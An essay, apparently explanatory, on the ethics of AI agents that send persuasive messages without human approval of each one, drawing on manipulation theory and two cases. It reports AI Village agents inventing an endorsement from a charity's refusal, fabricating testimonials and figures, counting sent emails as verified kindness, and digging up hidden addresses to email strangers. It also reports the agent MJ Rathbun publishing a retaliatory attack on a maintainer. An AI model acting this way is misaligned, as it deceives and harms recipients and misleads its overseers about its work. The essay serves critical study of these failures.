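# The ethics of AI systems that persuade people without human approval of each message

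## Automated persuasion and the approval step

Automated persuasion is the use of software to write messages meant to change what people believe or do. The software is usually an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or an advertising account. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Companies run these agents to find customers, and other people run them to campaign, raise money or win arguments. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it a goal and lets it run. The developer, usually a different party, is the company or group that trained the language model.

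Persuading a thousand strangers by letter used to require someone to write the letter, so at least one person had read it. With an AI agent, the operator can choose whether a person reads each message before it goes out. The ethical problems start with what the operator can no longer know or prevent without that review.

### The persuasion loop

A persuasion loop is a cycle in which a system writes messages, sends them, measures the response and uses it to write the next ones. HubSpot, which makes customer-management software, sells a "prospecting agent" that looks for potential buyers and emails them. The October 2026 version of HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* explains the whole loop setting by setting.

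The operator first writes down a goal and some background: what the company sells, which problems the product solves, and what the recipient should do next, typically book a meeting. The operator then names the kinds of company and job to target. The agent monitors those companies for "intent signals", such as fresh funding or signs that somebody there is researching a relevant topic, and suggests people to write to. Operators can also have people enrolled automatically when they view a certain web page or go silent for a set number of days. The agent drafts emails to each person from the seller's records, which may hold up to a year of page views, calls, meeting notes and email opens. It sends them at the times with the highest open rate, within hours the operator has chosen. In the mode called "Agent determines steps", each following email depends on what the recipient did after the last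 one, up to a maximum number of emails that the operator sets.

An AI system can also revise its messages using responses from a whole audience. Amazon Ads' *What is agentic AI?* describes agents that launch campaigns, test variations and shift budgets without human approval of each action, though the company says oversight remains for critical decisions. When agents adjust campaigns this way, one person's click affects what other people see.

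Software has long sent messages automatically. For a scheduled newsletter, a person writes one text and software sends it at a set time. In a mail merge, a person writes a letter with gaps, and software fills in names and companies from a table. In both cases a person has read every sentence, though not necessarily every finished copy. *Sending behavior options*, a help page for the messaging service Customer.io, describes a switch that either holds such messages as drafts for inspection or sends them automatically. HubSpot's switch looks similar, but when the operator turns on automatic sending, the text has not yet been generated. HubSpot also allows a mix, in which a user writes an email by hand and leaves a slot for generated text.

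### Where a person can stand

The strictest arrangement is per-action approval, which requires a person to accept each message or other external action before it happens. HubSpot calls this option "Review emails" and notifies the employee whose name is on the draft when it is ready. Adobe's *Outbound Workflows* describes a similar product in which nothing goes out unapproved, but one approval covers a recipient's whole sequence of emails, which may run for weeks, and the user can select many recipients at once. Adobe advises users to approve only what they have reviewed. Whether people read what they approve is covered later, in the discussion of oversight.

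Under campaign approval, a person approves the plan, and the agent then writes and sends the emails without anyone reviewing each one. HubSpot's "Send without review" works this way. Before publishing, the operator can generate sample emails for one contact, and those samples may be the only emails by the agent that anyone at the company reads.

With a veto instead of an approval step, messages go out unless someone stops them. HubSpot users can remove a contact from a campaign or pause the agent's spending. Rewriting the agent's instructions affects only people who join the campaign afterwards, while everyone already in it continues with the old version. Reviewing messages after they are sent gives users even less control. Adobe's product keeps an outbox of the automated emails sent in a user's name, and checking it can help later recipients but not people who have already received an email.

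None of these positions follows from how capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user, from steering every step to merely observing, and argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Microsoft sells its sales agent in two modes, one that drafts outreach emails for a salesperson and one that contacts customers on its own. It describes the second mode as a way to reach hundreds of people at once, chiefly low-priority prospects whom salespeople have no time to contact. Requiring a salesperson to read each email would remove most of the reason for using it.

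People also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving actions in advance to something like a veto, and Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

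That is sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it works badly for persuasion. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, and the company's example of one was sending an email to a customer.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion here means any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate, which is better called rational persuasion. Deception means causing a false belief, such as one about a product, an event or who is speaking. It differs from lying because a lie may convince no one, and a person can deceive others using only true sentences.

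Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that works by hiding itself, exploiting a weakness or otherwise bypassing a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about which of these matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys several families of definition and notes that some writers think no definition will work. Legislators have their own definitions, which this report covers with the laws. Three philosophical accounts are especially useful for automated messages.

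Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence. It either works without the target's awareness or keeps the target from becoming aware by defeating assumptions people can normally rely on. They include the second condition because nobody knows all the causes of their own choices. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can tell, without knowing any psychology, that health officials want people to quit, so the influence is not hidden. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to print the picture, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking. Open temptation is not manipulation on this account, because friends who parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink are giving that person a bad reason, but the person can see what they are doing.

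Many philosophers think that requiring manipulation to be hidden leaves out too much. Guilt trips and nagging are rarely hidden, and most people would call them manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who recognises the baby-product advertisements that follow her around the internet, tries to ignore them, and still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. He also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so what the manipulator did depends on how alert the victim was. This objection seems right, at least about what to blame people for.

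The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation starts from trickery. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and fear should fit the danger. Noggle (1996, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". This covers exaggerated fears as well as falsehoods, but it does not obviously cover pressure, as when a patient takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset otherwise. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) therefore argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement. Since that is also a kind of error, Noggle defines manipulation in general as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Whether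 pressure always works this way is still disputed.

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, chooses a method of bringing that about, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. A politician who offers sound arguments only because they poll well would count as a manipulator. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), because a manipulator may take great care over everything except the other person's reasons.

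### Intention, and why software makes it awkward

Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden. Noggle's definition refers to an attempt, which also implies an aim. Klenk's earlier version requires only an aim to have an effect, not a wish to mislead. The 2024 version doesn't require any aim. The influence only needs to have the function of affecting people, as a video site's recommendations have the function of keeping viewers watching.

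The difference seldom matters with a human salesperson, who chose the words and can explain them. When nobody reviews the messages, the operator intends to book meetings but has no intention about any particular sentence. Whether a language model has intentions of its own is disputed. So a message could have every feature of a manipulative one even though nobody had the state of mind that two of the three accounts require.

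The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat software that influences people without intending to. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and conclude that such software never manipulates, say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care. Susser and colleagues offer a partial remedy with the term "manipulative practice", meaning a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An investigator then doesn't have to prove what happened in each recipient's head. But the term still depends on their definition of manipulation, which requires that the influence be intentionally hidden.

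### One email, three verdicts

Suppose that a payroll-software company tells its agent to book demonstrations with owners of small firms, and turns review off. The agent finds Dana, who has a bakery with nine employees. Earlier emails that compared prices drew replies from 2% of recipients, and those that mentioned tax penalties drew 5%. On Sunday evening, when owners open the most mail, Dana gets this:

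> Hi Dana, congratulations on the three new hires! A lot of owners first hear about a payroll mistake when the penalty letter arrives. Two bakeries near you switched to us this month. I've kept Thursday at ten free for you and would hate to give it away. Sam

The hires, the penalty letters and the two bakeries are real. Sam is a real salesperson whose address the operator picked as the sender, but Sam has not seen the email and has not kept any time free. Penalties are rare for firms as small as Dana's.

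The email is deceptive if Dana believes that Sam wrote to her and saved her a place. Is it also manipulative?

On the hidden-influence account, most of the email's influence is in the open. Dana recognizes a sales pitch and can guess that sellers use whatever lines work. But she cannot easily guess that no person looked at her bakery and thought of her. If she answers out of courtesy to Sam, she is relying on a normally safe assumption that is false here. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the operator intended the concealment. An operator who chose Sam's address so that owners would take the email for a personal note did intend it. If the operator simply left the default sender in place, there was no manipulation on the strict definition, although Dana's experience is the same.

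On Noggle's account, the worry is faulty. The line about the penalty letter makes a remote danger seem large, and the invented appointment may push Dana into a call that she thinks is pointless. On the 1996 version, however, influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the induced state as faulty, and the operator has no opinion of a sentence it never read. Anne Barnhill and other philosophers with similar accounts use an objective standard, under which it is enough that the worry is misplaced and probably against Dana's interest.

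Klenk's account gives the quickest answer. The penalty line is in the email because 5% is more than 2%, and nothing in the loop checked whether the line gave Dana a reason to buy, so the email is manipulative. It would still be manipulative if penalties were common among bakeries and the warning helped her, which is a strange result. Klenk accepts such results because, on this view, "manipulative" describes a method and leaves open whether using it was wrong. Parents, for example, often manipulate small children. The drawback is that the label fits almost any subject line a marketing department has tested for clicks, and Klenk concedes that the account could cover too many AI systems. Of the three accounts, it is the most useful for identifying what an unattended loop does, but the least useful for deciding which uses of such loops deserve blame.

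According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests a practical way around the impasse, which is to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. For automated messages, the complaints reduce to five questions.

1. Did the recipients agree to contact? Dana may have done no more than view a web page.
2. Was the content true, including what it implied about who was speaking?
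3. Did it respect the recipients' judgement, on whichever of the three accounts one finds convincing?
4. Who was watching, and could that person have stopped the message before it arrived?
5. Who answers for it? Sam's name is on the email, the operator set the goal, and the developer trained the model that chose the words, so each can point to another. Philosophers call the possibility that none of them is fully to blame a responsibility gap.

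## AI Village: unsolicited emails to charities and programmers

AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the real internet while anyone can watch. At Christmas 2025, one of them emailed a thank-you note to a well-known programmer, who was furious. The agent wasn't selling anything and plainly disclosed that it was an AI system, so this is a good case for asking whether consent to contact matters by itself. Two months earlier, agents in the same project had emailed charities, and the problem in that case was that most of the emails were untrue.

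### How the agents work

Sage, a US charity, runs the AI Village and the website AI Digest, which is meant to help the public understand what AI can do (AI Digest, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*). According to *How the AI Village works*, by the project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, each agent has its own computer, a Google account with email, and access to a group chat with the other agents. The model receives a prompt, chooses one action such as a click or a chat message, gets a screenshot of the result, and repeats the process. Staff usually set a new goal on a Monday and then send one to four more messages a week, because they want to see what the agents do unaided. In 2025 nobody at Sage approved the emails before the agents sent them.

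A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so after every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep and start a new session with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. When an agent writes its tenth email, it relies on its notes about the first nine and on recent chat messages, often without rereading those emails.

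### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 the agents received the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. They built a web page that tells people which government benefits they may qualify for, and planned to promote it on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they turned to email and wrote to more than 50 organisations in a day. These details come from AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a Claude-written summary with a warning about possible inaccuracies.

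Only one charity gave a real answer: Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty, declined. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's Shoshannah Tekofsky reports that two agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, each received an explicit refusal from a different Heifer representative. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 treated its refusal as good news: "this shows they read and reviewed our tool." Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the reply was probably automated. If so, perhaps nobody at Heifer had opened the tool.

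Sonnet 4.5 then posted in the group chat that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. According to Kozobarich, the agents wrote this into memory as something to include in all future outreach. On 29 October they sent follow-up emails that combined Heifer's supposed approval with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

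The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, when another agent had done so. One email named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to join. Opus 4.1 had its own refusal from Heifer on file but eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Other emails claimed that Heifer had used it to check more than 100 million people and had saved 90% of the time that manual screening took.

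Sonnet 4.5's first inference was an ordinary mistake, and the other agents had little reason to doubt its report. Note-taking then made the error worse. Kozobarich points out that when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes, it keeps the conclusions but drops the uncertainty attached to them. The goal also gave the agents a reason to overstate the endorsement, since a stronger one makes a better sales line. No step required an agent to go back and read what Heifer had written.

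Memory loss cannot be the whole explanation. Tekofsky found that Opus 4.1's notes contained both Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" and Opus 4.1's own record of the refusal, which Tekofsky calls "doublethink". The false claims in the agents' next campaign did not come from a shared mistake either. In November the agents built a daily word puzzle and emailed games journalists, podcasters, teachers and health organisations about it. Most were accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Sonnet 3.7, an older Claude model that had until then seemed the most truthful agent in the project, supplied testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the start, telling a video maker that it had followed the channel "for years".

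### Falsehood without a stated lie

These models write out reasoning before they act, and Tekofsky found no passage in which a Claude agent stated an intention to deceive the recipients. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for the puzzle game, its reasoning read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This gave a purpose for the numbers but did not mention whether they were true. Klenk's account of manipulation, in which the influencer is indifferent to the other person's reasons, fits this better than any account that requires a wish to mislead.

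In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the team had not noticed a single case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a later, larger search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken. That is fewer than one case per thousand summaries, but it includes only intentions that an agent put into words.

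A false endorsement misleads a charity deciding whether to recommend the tool, regardless of why the agents made it. The reason matters a great deal to an operator, though, because it affects which safeguards work. A monitor that searched the agents' reasoning for plans to deceive would have let the Heifer emails through, while a person who had read Heifer's reply would have stopped them. A later section discusses whether training can produce such falsehoods.

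### Who received the emails, and which models wrote them

The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns, and Tekofsky reports that most contained factual errors or made-up claims. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

The agents' own records looked much better. During the puzzle campaign they ran a simple persuasion loop, choosing new recipients based on the bounce and click rates of earlier emails. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, also a machine-written summary, reports that they recorded all 60 emails to healthcare organisations as delivered, with a click rate of 29%, while 21% of emails to technology and gaming addresses bounced. These figures are hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's. Even if they were right, the game had attracted only 25 visitors by the end. The loop also measured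 only deliveries and clicks, so a false testimonial that drew clicks would have counted as a success.

The other companies' models sent fewer emails. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven, all truthful. OpenAI's GPT-5 also sent seven, with the same false claims about Heifer and the same made-up endorsements as the Claude agents. OpenAI's o3 sent none, though it often invented placeholder data and later treated it as real. These results are not enough to rank the companies. The Claude agents' first five to ten puzzle emails were mostly accurate, so Gemini's seven truthful emails do not show whether its fiftieth would have been truthful. Gemini was also locked out of its email for at least a day of the poverty campaign. The project ran only one copy of each model, with one set of notes, so a difference between two agents could come from the model or from something in an agent's memory.

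### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December 2025, ten agents received a new goal to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the agents had confirmation that the person appreciated it.

Several agents chose email as their way of being kind. On the first day, Haiku 4.5 sent 24 messages of thanks and Opus 4.5 sent 11. On the second day the figures were 31 and 12, and a Claude Sonnet agent wrote to 14 craft bloggers. The running tally of "verified acts" was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. The agents counted an act as verified, under a procedure they called "Law M", once the sender had seen Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that the Sent folder had grown by one. This confirmed that an email had been sent, but not that the recipient welcomed it. One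 warm reply came from a chair-caning business in Canada, and the agents treated it as validation of the whole effort, much as they had treated Heifer's refusal.

They had also become better at finding email addresses. Programmers publish changes to their code on GitHub, and each change carries its author's email address, which the site normally does not display. Opus 4.5 could find it by adding ".patch" to the change's web address, which brings up a raw version that includes the email address. This works even for people whose profiles hide their address.

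That is how Opus 4.5 reached Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the text encoding UTF-8. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reconstructs the sequence from the project's public logs. Opus 4.5 reported finding the address at 18:37 universal time on Christmas Day, typed a subject line and six paragraphs of praise, and sent the email at 18:43. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and to Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, and it immediately began looking for a fourth recipient.

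Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a stream of abuse and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Much of his anger was about the money and hardware the AI industry consumes, so the post is weak evidence about consent. Two other complaints were about the contact itself. Van Rossum replied only "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter.

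On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Some agents began preparing contributions to other people's software instead, and 37 minutes later the staff ruled out unrequested code and comments on GitHub too. The agents then wrote a field guide to "consent-centric kindness" that included a decision tree. They could evidently state the principle once somebody had raised it, which makes it more striking that they had not raised it themselves during four days of sending emails.

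### Whether a person has to decide

Willison thought Tekofsky's account of the autumn emails missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. He said that taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement".

Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet considered how to respond. The agents have email accounts because the project studies how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith expected the wasted time to be minimal, but granted that the team should probably have changed the instructions in the autumn, when the agents first wrote to charities. Tom Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* also quotes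 Binksmith's reply as saying that observing how agents approach open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

All of that may be true, but it explains only why the agents had email, not why no one read the emails before they were sent. Reviewing them would have taken little away from the experiment, because the agents could still have chosen the recipients and drafted the notes, and the team could have studied both, without anything reaching Pike.

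Willison's principle is too broad, however. Someone who has signed up for reminders has no reason to care whether a human decides to send each one. Nor does a human decision make contact acceptable, since ordinary spammers also decide to write to strangers. The principle is strongest where the recipient has agreed to nothing, because only the sender can then ask beforehand whether the recipient would want the message. If an agent sends it and the operator never sees the recipient's name, only the agent can consider that question. Binksmith later wrote that the agents often overestimated how much people would value their outreach, or didn't consider this at all, which supports Willison's view better than anything in his own post.

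Willison came to accept one part of the response, which was telling the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. He had first thought this weak compared with disabling their accounts. But an agent with a computer and internet access can register for free email elsewhere, so it would need the instruction even if its account were disabled.

### Whether a label and a kind purpose can replace consent

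Pike's email disclosed more than most automated messages do. "From AI, Public" preceded the subject, the signature named the model and the project, and a notice at the bottom repeated that an AI system was writing. This improves on the usual practice and avoids two complaints about AI-written emails. The investor Paul Graham, quoted in Willison (2026), says that reading an email written by AI and signed by a human "feels like being lied to". The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, calls personalised AI emails fundamentally dishonest when they are made to look as if they come from their owner.

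But recipients see a label only after the email has arrived. It makes the email easier to delete, but doesn't let them choose whether to receive it. In a post for DB Pro, a person who got two openly AI-written sales emails after posting on the programmers' forum Hacker News called them relevant, brief and honest about their origin. The writer still objected, because a forum post invites discussion on that forum and is "not an invitation to use my inbox". Even with the label on Pike's email, some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the sender had the name of Anthropic's model. According to the notice in the email, the project also publishes conversations with its agents by default, so Pike could not count on complaining in private.

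The email's kind purpose is a stronger defense. Some readers on Hacker News found the outrage absurd. In a thread started by benatkin, one of them pointed out that relatives send emails with less meaning than this one. In the thread under suralind's comment, habryka argued that the email was unlike marketing because nobody was using a model for personal gain. These readers are right that a single unwanted thank-you email does almost no harm.

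Still, it is doubtful that the email conveyed any gratitude. Nobody at Sage had decided to thank Pike, and as another commenter objected, an email that no one decided to send as thanks is hard to call a thank-you. More importantly, a good purpose is only the sender's opinion of what will please the recipient. Consent exists to check that opinion, so the opinion cannot replace consent. For example, people who hide their email address have already partly answered whether they want strangers to write to them, and using the ".patch" trick to find it would be rude even if a human admirer did it by hand.

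People can reasonably send a first message without getting permission in advance. Otherwise, readers couldn't write to authors and small charities couldn't approach large ones. Despite the complaints about AI email, Sloan thinks cold emails are fine if they are either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. People tolerate letters from strangers because they expect such letters to be fairly rare and somebody to have meant them. An agent with an open-ended goal and its own email account violates both expectations.

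### When another email costs nothing

Writing a decent letter to a stranger used to take perhaps half an hour, which limited how many people would do it. The recipient could also infer something from the effort. With an agent, the sender no longer has to spend that time, but reading the letter takes the recipient as long as before. In suralind's thread, the user hijodelsol complained that this is disrespectful because the sender considers the note not worth their own time but expects the recipient to spend time reading it.

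Binksmith's remark about minimal wasted time is correct for one project but misleading if many operators do the same. Suppose 10,000 operators each run a well-meaning agent, and each agent thanks Rob Pike once a year. Pike would receive about 27 thank-you notes a day. No single operator would have done anything worth complaining about, but notes from people who had used Go for a decade would be lost among the rest. Sloan describes this as a rising "noise floor" that makes it harder for sincere writers to reach anyone. The DB Pro post adds that people may share less about their work publicly once every detail can become material for a pitch. Agents can also send emails much faster than Opus 4.5 did by clicking through Gmail. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes six emails arriving from one agent within a minute.

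The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, where "bulk" means substantially similar messages sent at scale. Emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* cites this definition and describes the Village emails as a textbook case. However, an agent can write every recipient a different letter, which makes the similarity harder to show without reducing the burden on recipients. Email marketing law, which a later section covers, is also of limited use here because the emails advertised nothing.

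### The rules since then

The staff tightened their December 2025 ban in the spring, when the agents ran a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. A post by the agent gemini-3-1-pro, *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), quotes the staff as extending the rule to "websites that haven't expressed their interest in you posting there". As a result, the agent dropped a campaign it had planned for a forum for small software businesses. By the time of its later post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), agents could propose outreach but had to wait for approval of each piece.

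An agent that wants to contact a person, or post on a site meant for people, must now submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool. According to Binksmith, staff approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the person receiving it. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first or to contact AI systems outside the project. AI Village's newsletter lists the same rules, although by then the agents were running eight hours a day instead of four. The criterion for this per-action approval is a good one because it makes the reviewer consider the recipient, which the agents had failed to do. The system still relies on the agents to use the tool and obey a refusal.

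The fundraiser brought in $510, compared with about $2,000 for a similar one in 2025. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience rather than to the rules. That audience had been the main source of donations in 2025. The agents mostly promoted the fundraiser to other AI agents. On ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

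The approval tool controls whom the agents approach but does little about mistakes that spread through their chat and notes. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money to a user of Manifold, a website for betting on future events. floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, traces what followed through the public logs. After someone broke into Opus 4.6's account, another agent announced in the chat that the people asking for repayment were running a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan, and the next day it refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount. floomf2653's link between the announcement and the refusal is a plausible interpretation of the logs. A rule about first contact did not protect the lender, who had chosen to deal with the agent.

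## MJ Rathbun: an agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Rathbun's operator was anonymous, whereas anyone could find out that Sage ran the AI Village agents, which had annoyed people with unwanted email. The operator did not come forward until six days later, and said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. The case raises the question of whether a person can set up an agent, stop watching it, and fairly deny responsibility for what it publishes.

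### From a rejected change to an article

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to it on GitHub, and a maintainer accepts or closes the proposal. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes a surge of poor submissions written with coding agents. To protect its volunteers' time, the project had begun to require every change to involve a human who could show that they understood it. Rathbun proposed swapping a slow function for a faster one in three places. Shambaugh closed the proposal, noting that the task was meant for human contributors.

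In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), Rathbun listed what it did next. It searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It used these to allege hypocrisy, saying that the project had accepted his 25% speedup but refused the agent's 36% one. It then published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and posted a link under the closed proposal, tagging Shambaugh. In the post, the agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and included the lesson "Research is weaponizable". By its account, the whole episode took two hours.

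### A hands-off set-up

The operator later published a statement, which Shambaugh reproduces. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer with little supervision. The operator gave the agent its own accounts and a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's personal files. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. It set up its own scheduled tasks to check GitHub for mentions, look for new projects and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The operator switched between models from several companies, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

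The operator's messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was bringing decisions to a person, who told it to stop, which is the opposite of per-action approval. In the statement, between two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context calls for "did not", and Shambaugh reads it that way.

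OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain-English file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no jailbreak (a trick prompt that gets a model past its safety training).

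Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the GitHub activity record he compiled, in which the article came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work, day and night. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator before the article appeared. A reader who commented as Évelyne suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack's tone differed so sharply from that of its earlier posts. Better evidence may no longer exist, because the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026).

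Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters which version is true, since both mean that personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That may be right about the danger to the public, but it is wrong about blame, as another commenter, ag, pointed out. An operator who ordered the article is its author, using an unusual tool. The defence "I did not write it" is worth considering only if the operator's account is true, so this discussion assumes that it is.

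### What the article tried to do

The agent tried to get Shambaugh to accept its code, or at least to make him ashamed of refusing it. It accused him of prejudice and used personal information from the wider internet to argue that he was "better than this". It also tried to recruit readers by asking whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who may contribute. In its log, it listed two possible next steps: appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers and checking whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". If it had revised its approach based on his response, this would have been a small persuasion loop aimed at one man.

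Shambaugh compares the episode to blackmail, which Anthropic's models had attempted in the company's internal tests. The comparison goes too far, because a blackmailer threatens to publish unless the victim complies, while Rathbun published first. Shambaugh also uses the word "bully", which fits better. Susser and colleagues would not count the pressure as manipulation, because nothing about it was hidden. On Noggle's later account, it would be manipulation if it was meant to make Shambaugh accept code against his better judgement just to end the accusations.

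Part of the article was true. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because an AI agent submitted it, and nobody had reviewed the code. The agent then speculated about his motive, writing that the proposal "threatened him", that he was insecure, and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". What Shambaugh had done makes this implausible. He had discovered the speedup himself, measured it and written up the solution. That took longer than making the change would have, but he wanted to leave an easy first task for a beginner. Since he had already solved the problem and given the solution away, he had little reason to feel threatened when an agent followed his instructions.

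The agent also presented a project's policy as one person's prejudice. Its comparison of 25% with 36% proved nothing, since the two figures came from different changes and only one of the tasks was at issue. Shambaugh adds that the article presented invented details as fact. The agent was also wrong that the code deserved acceptance, as the maintainers later concluded that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having. A commenter called John replied that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code for that reason. John may be right, but the maintainers had not yet reached that conclusion when Shambaugh closed the submission.

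The article nevertheless persuaded people, and its claims took far longer to check than to read. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports this as a quarter of the people who commented, but he was describing only the comments he had seen. His figure is an impression, and commenters are not a representative sample of readers. The support came mostly from places where someone had linked straight to the article, and less from places where readers saw his reply or the full GitHub discussion.

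Then the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with. In MJ Rathbun's case they had only an account, apparently named after Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans.

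### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the first of these ideas in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have some control over what happens. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition, such as the manufacturer who specified its behaviour or an operator who ignored the manual. But when a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour comes partly from experiences that nobody chose. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that it would face harms for which nobody could be held responsible by traditional standards.

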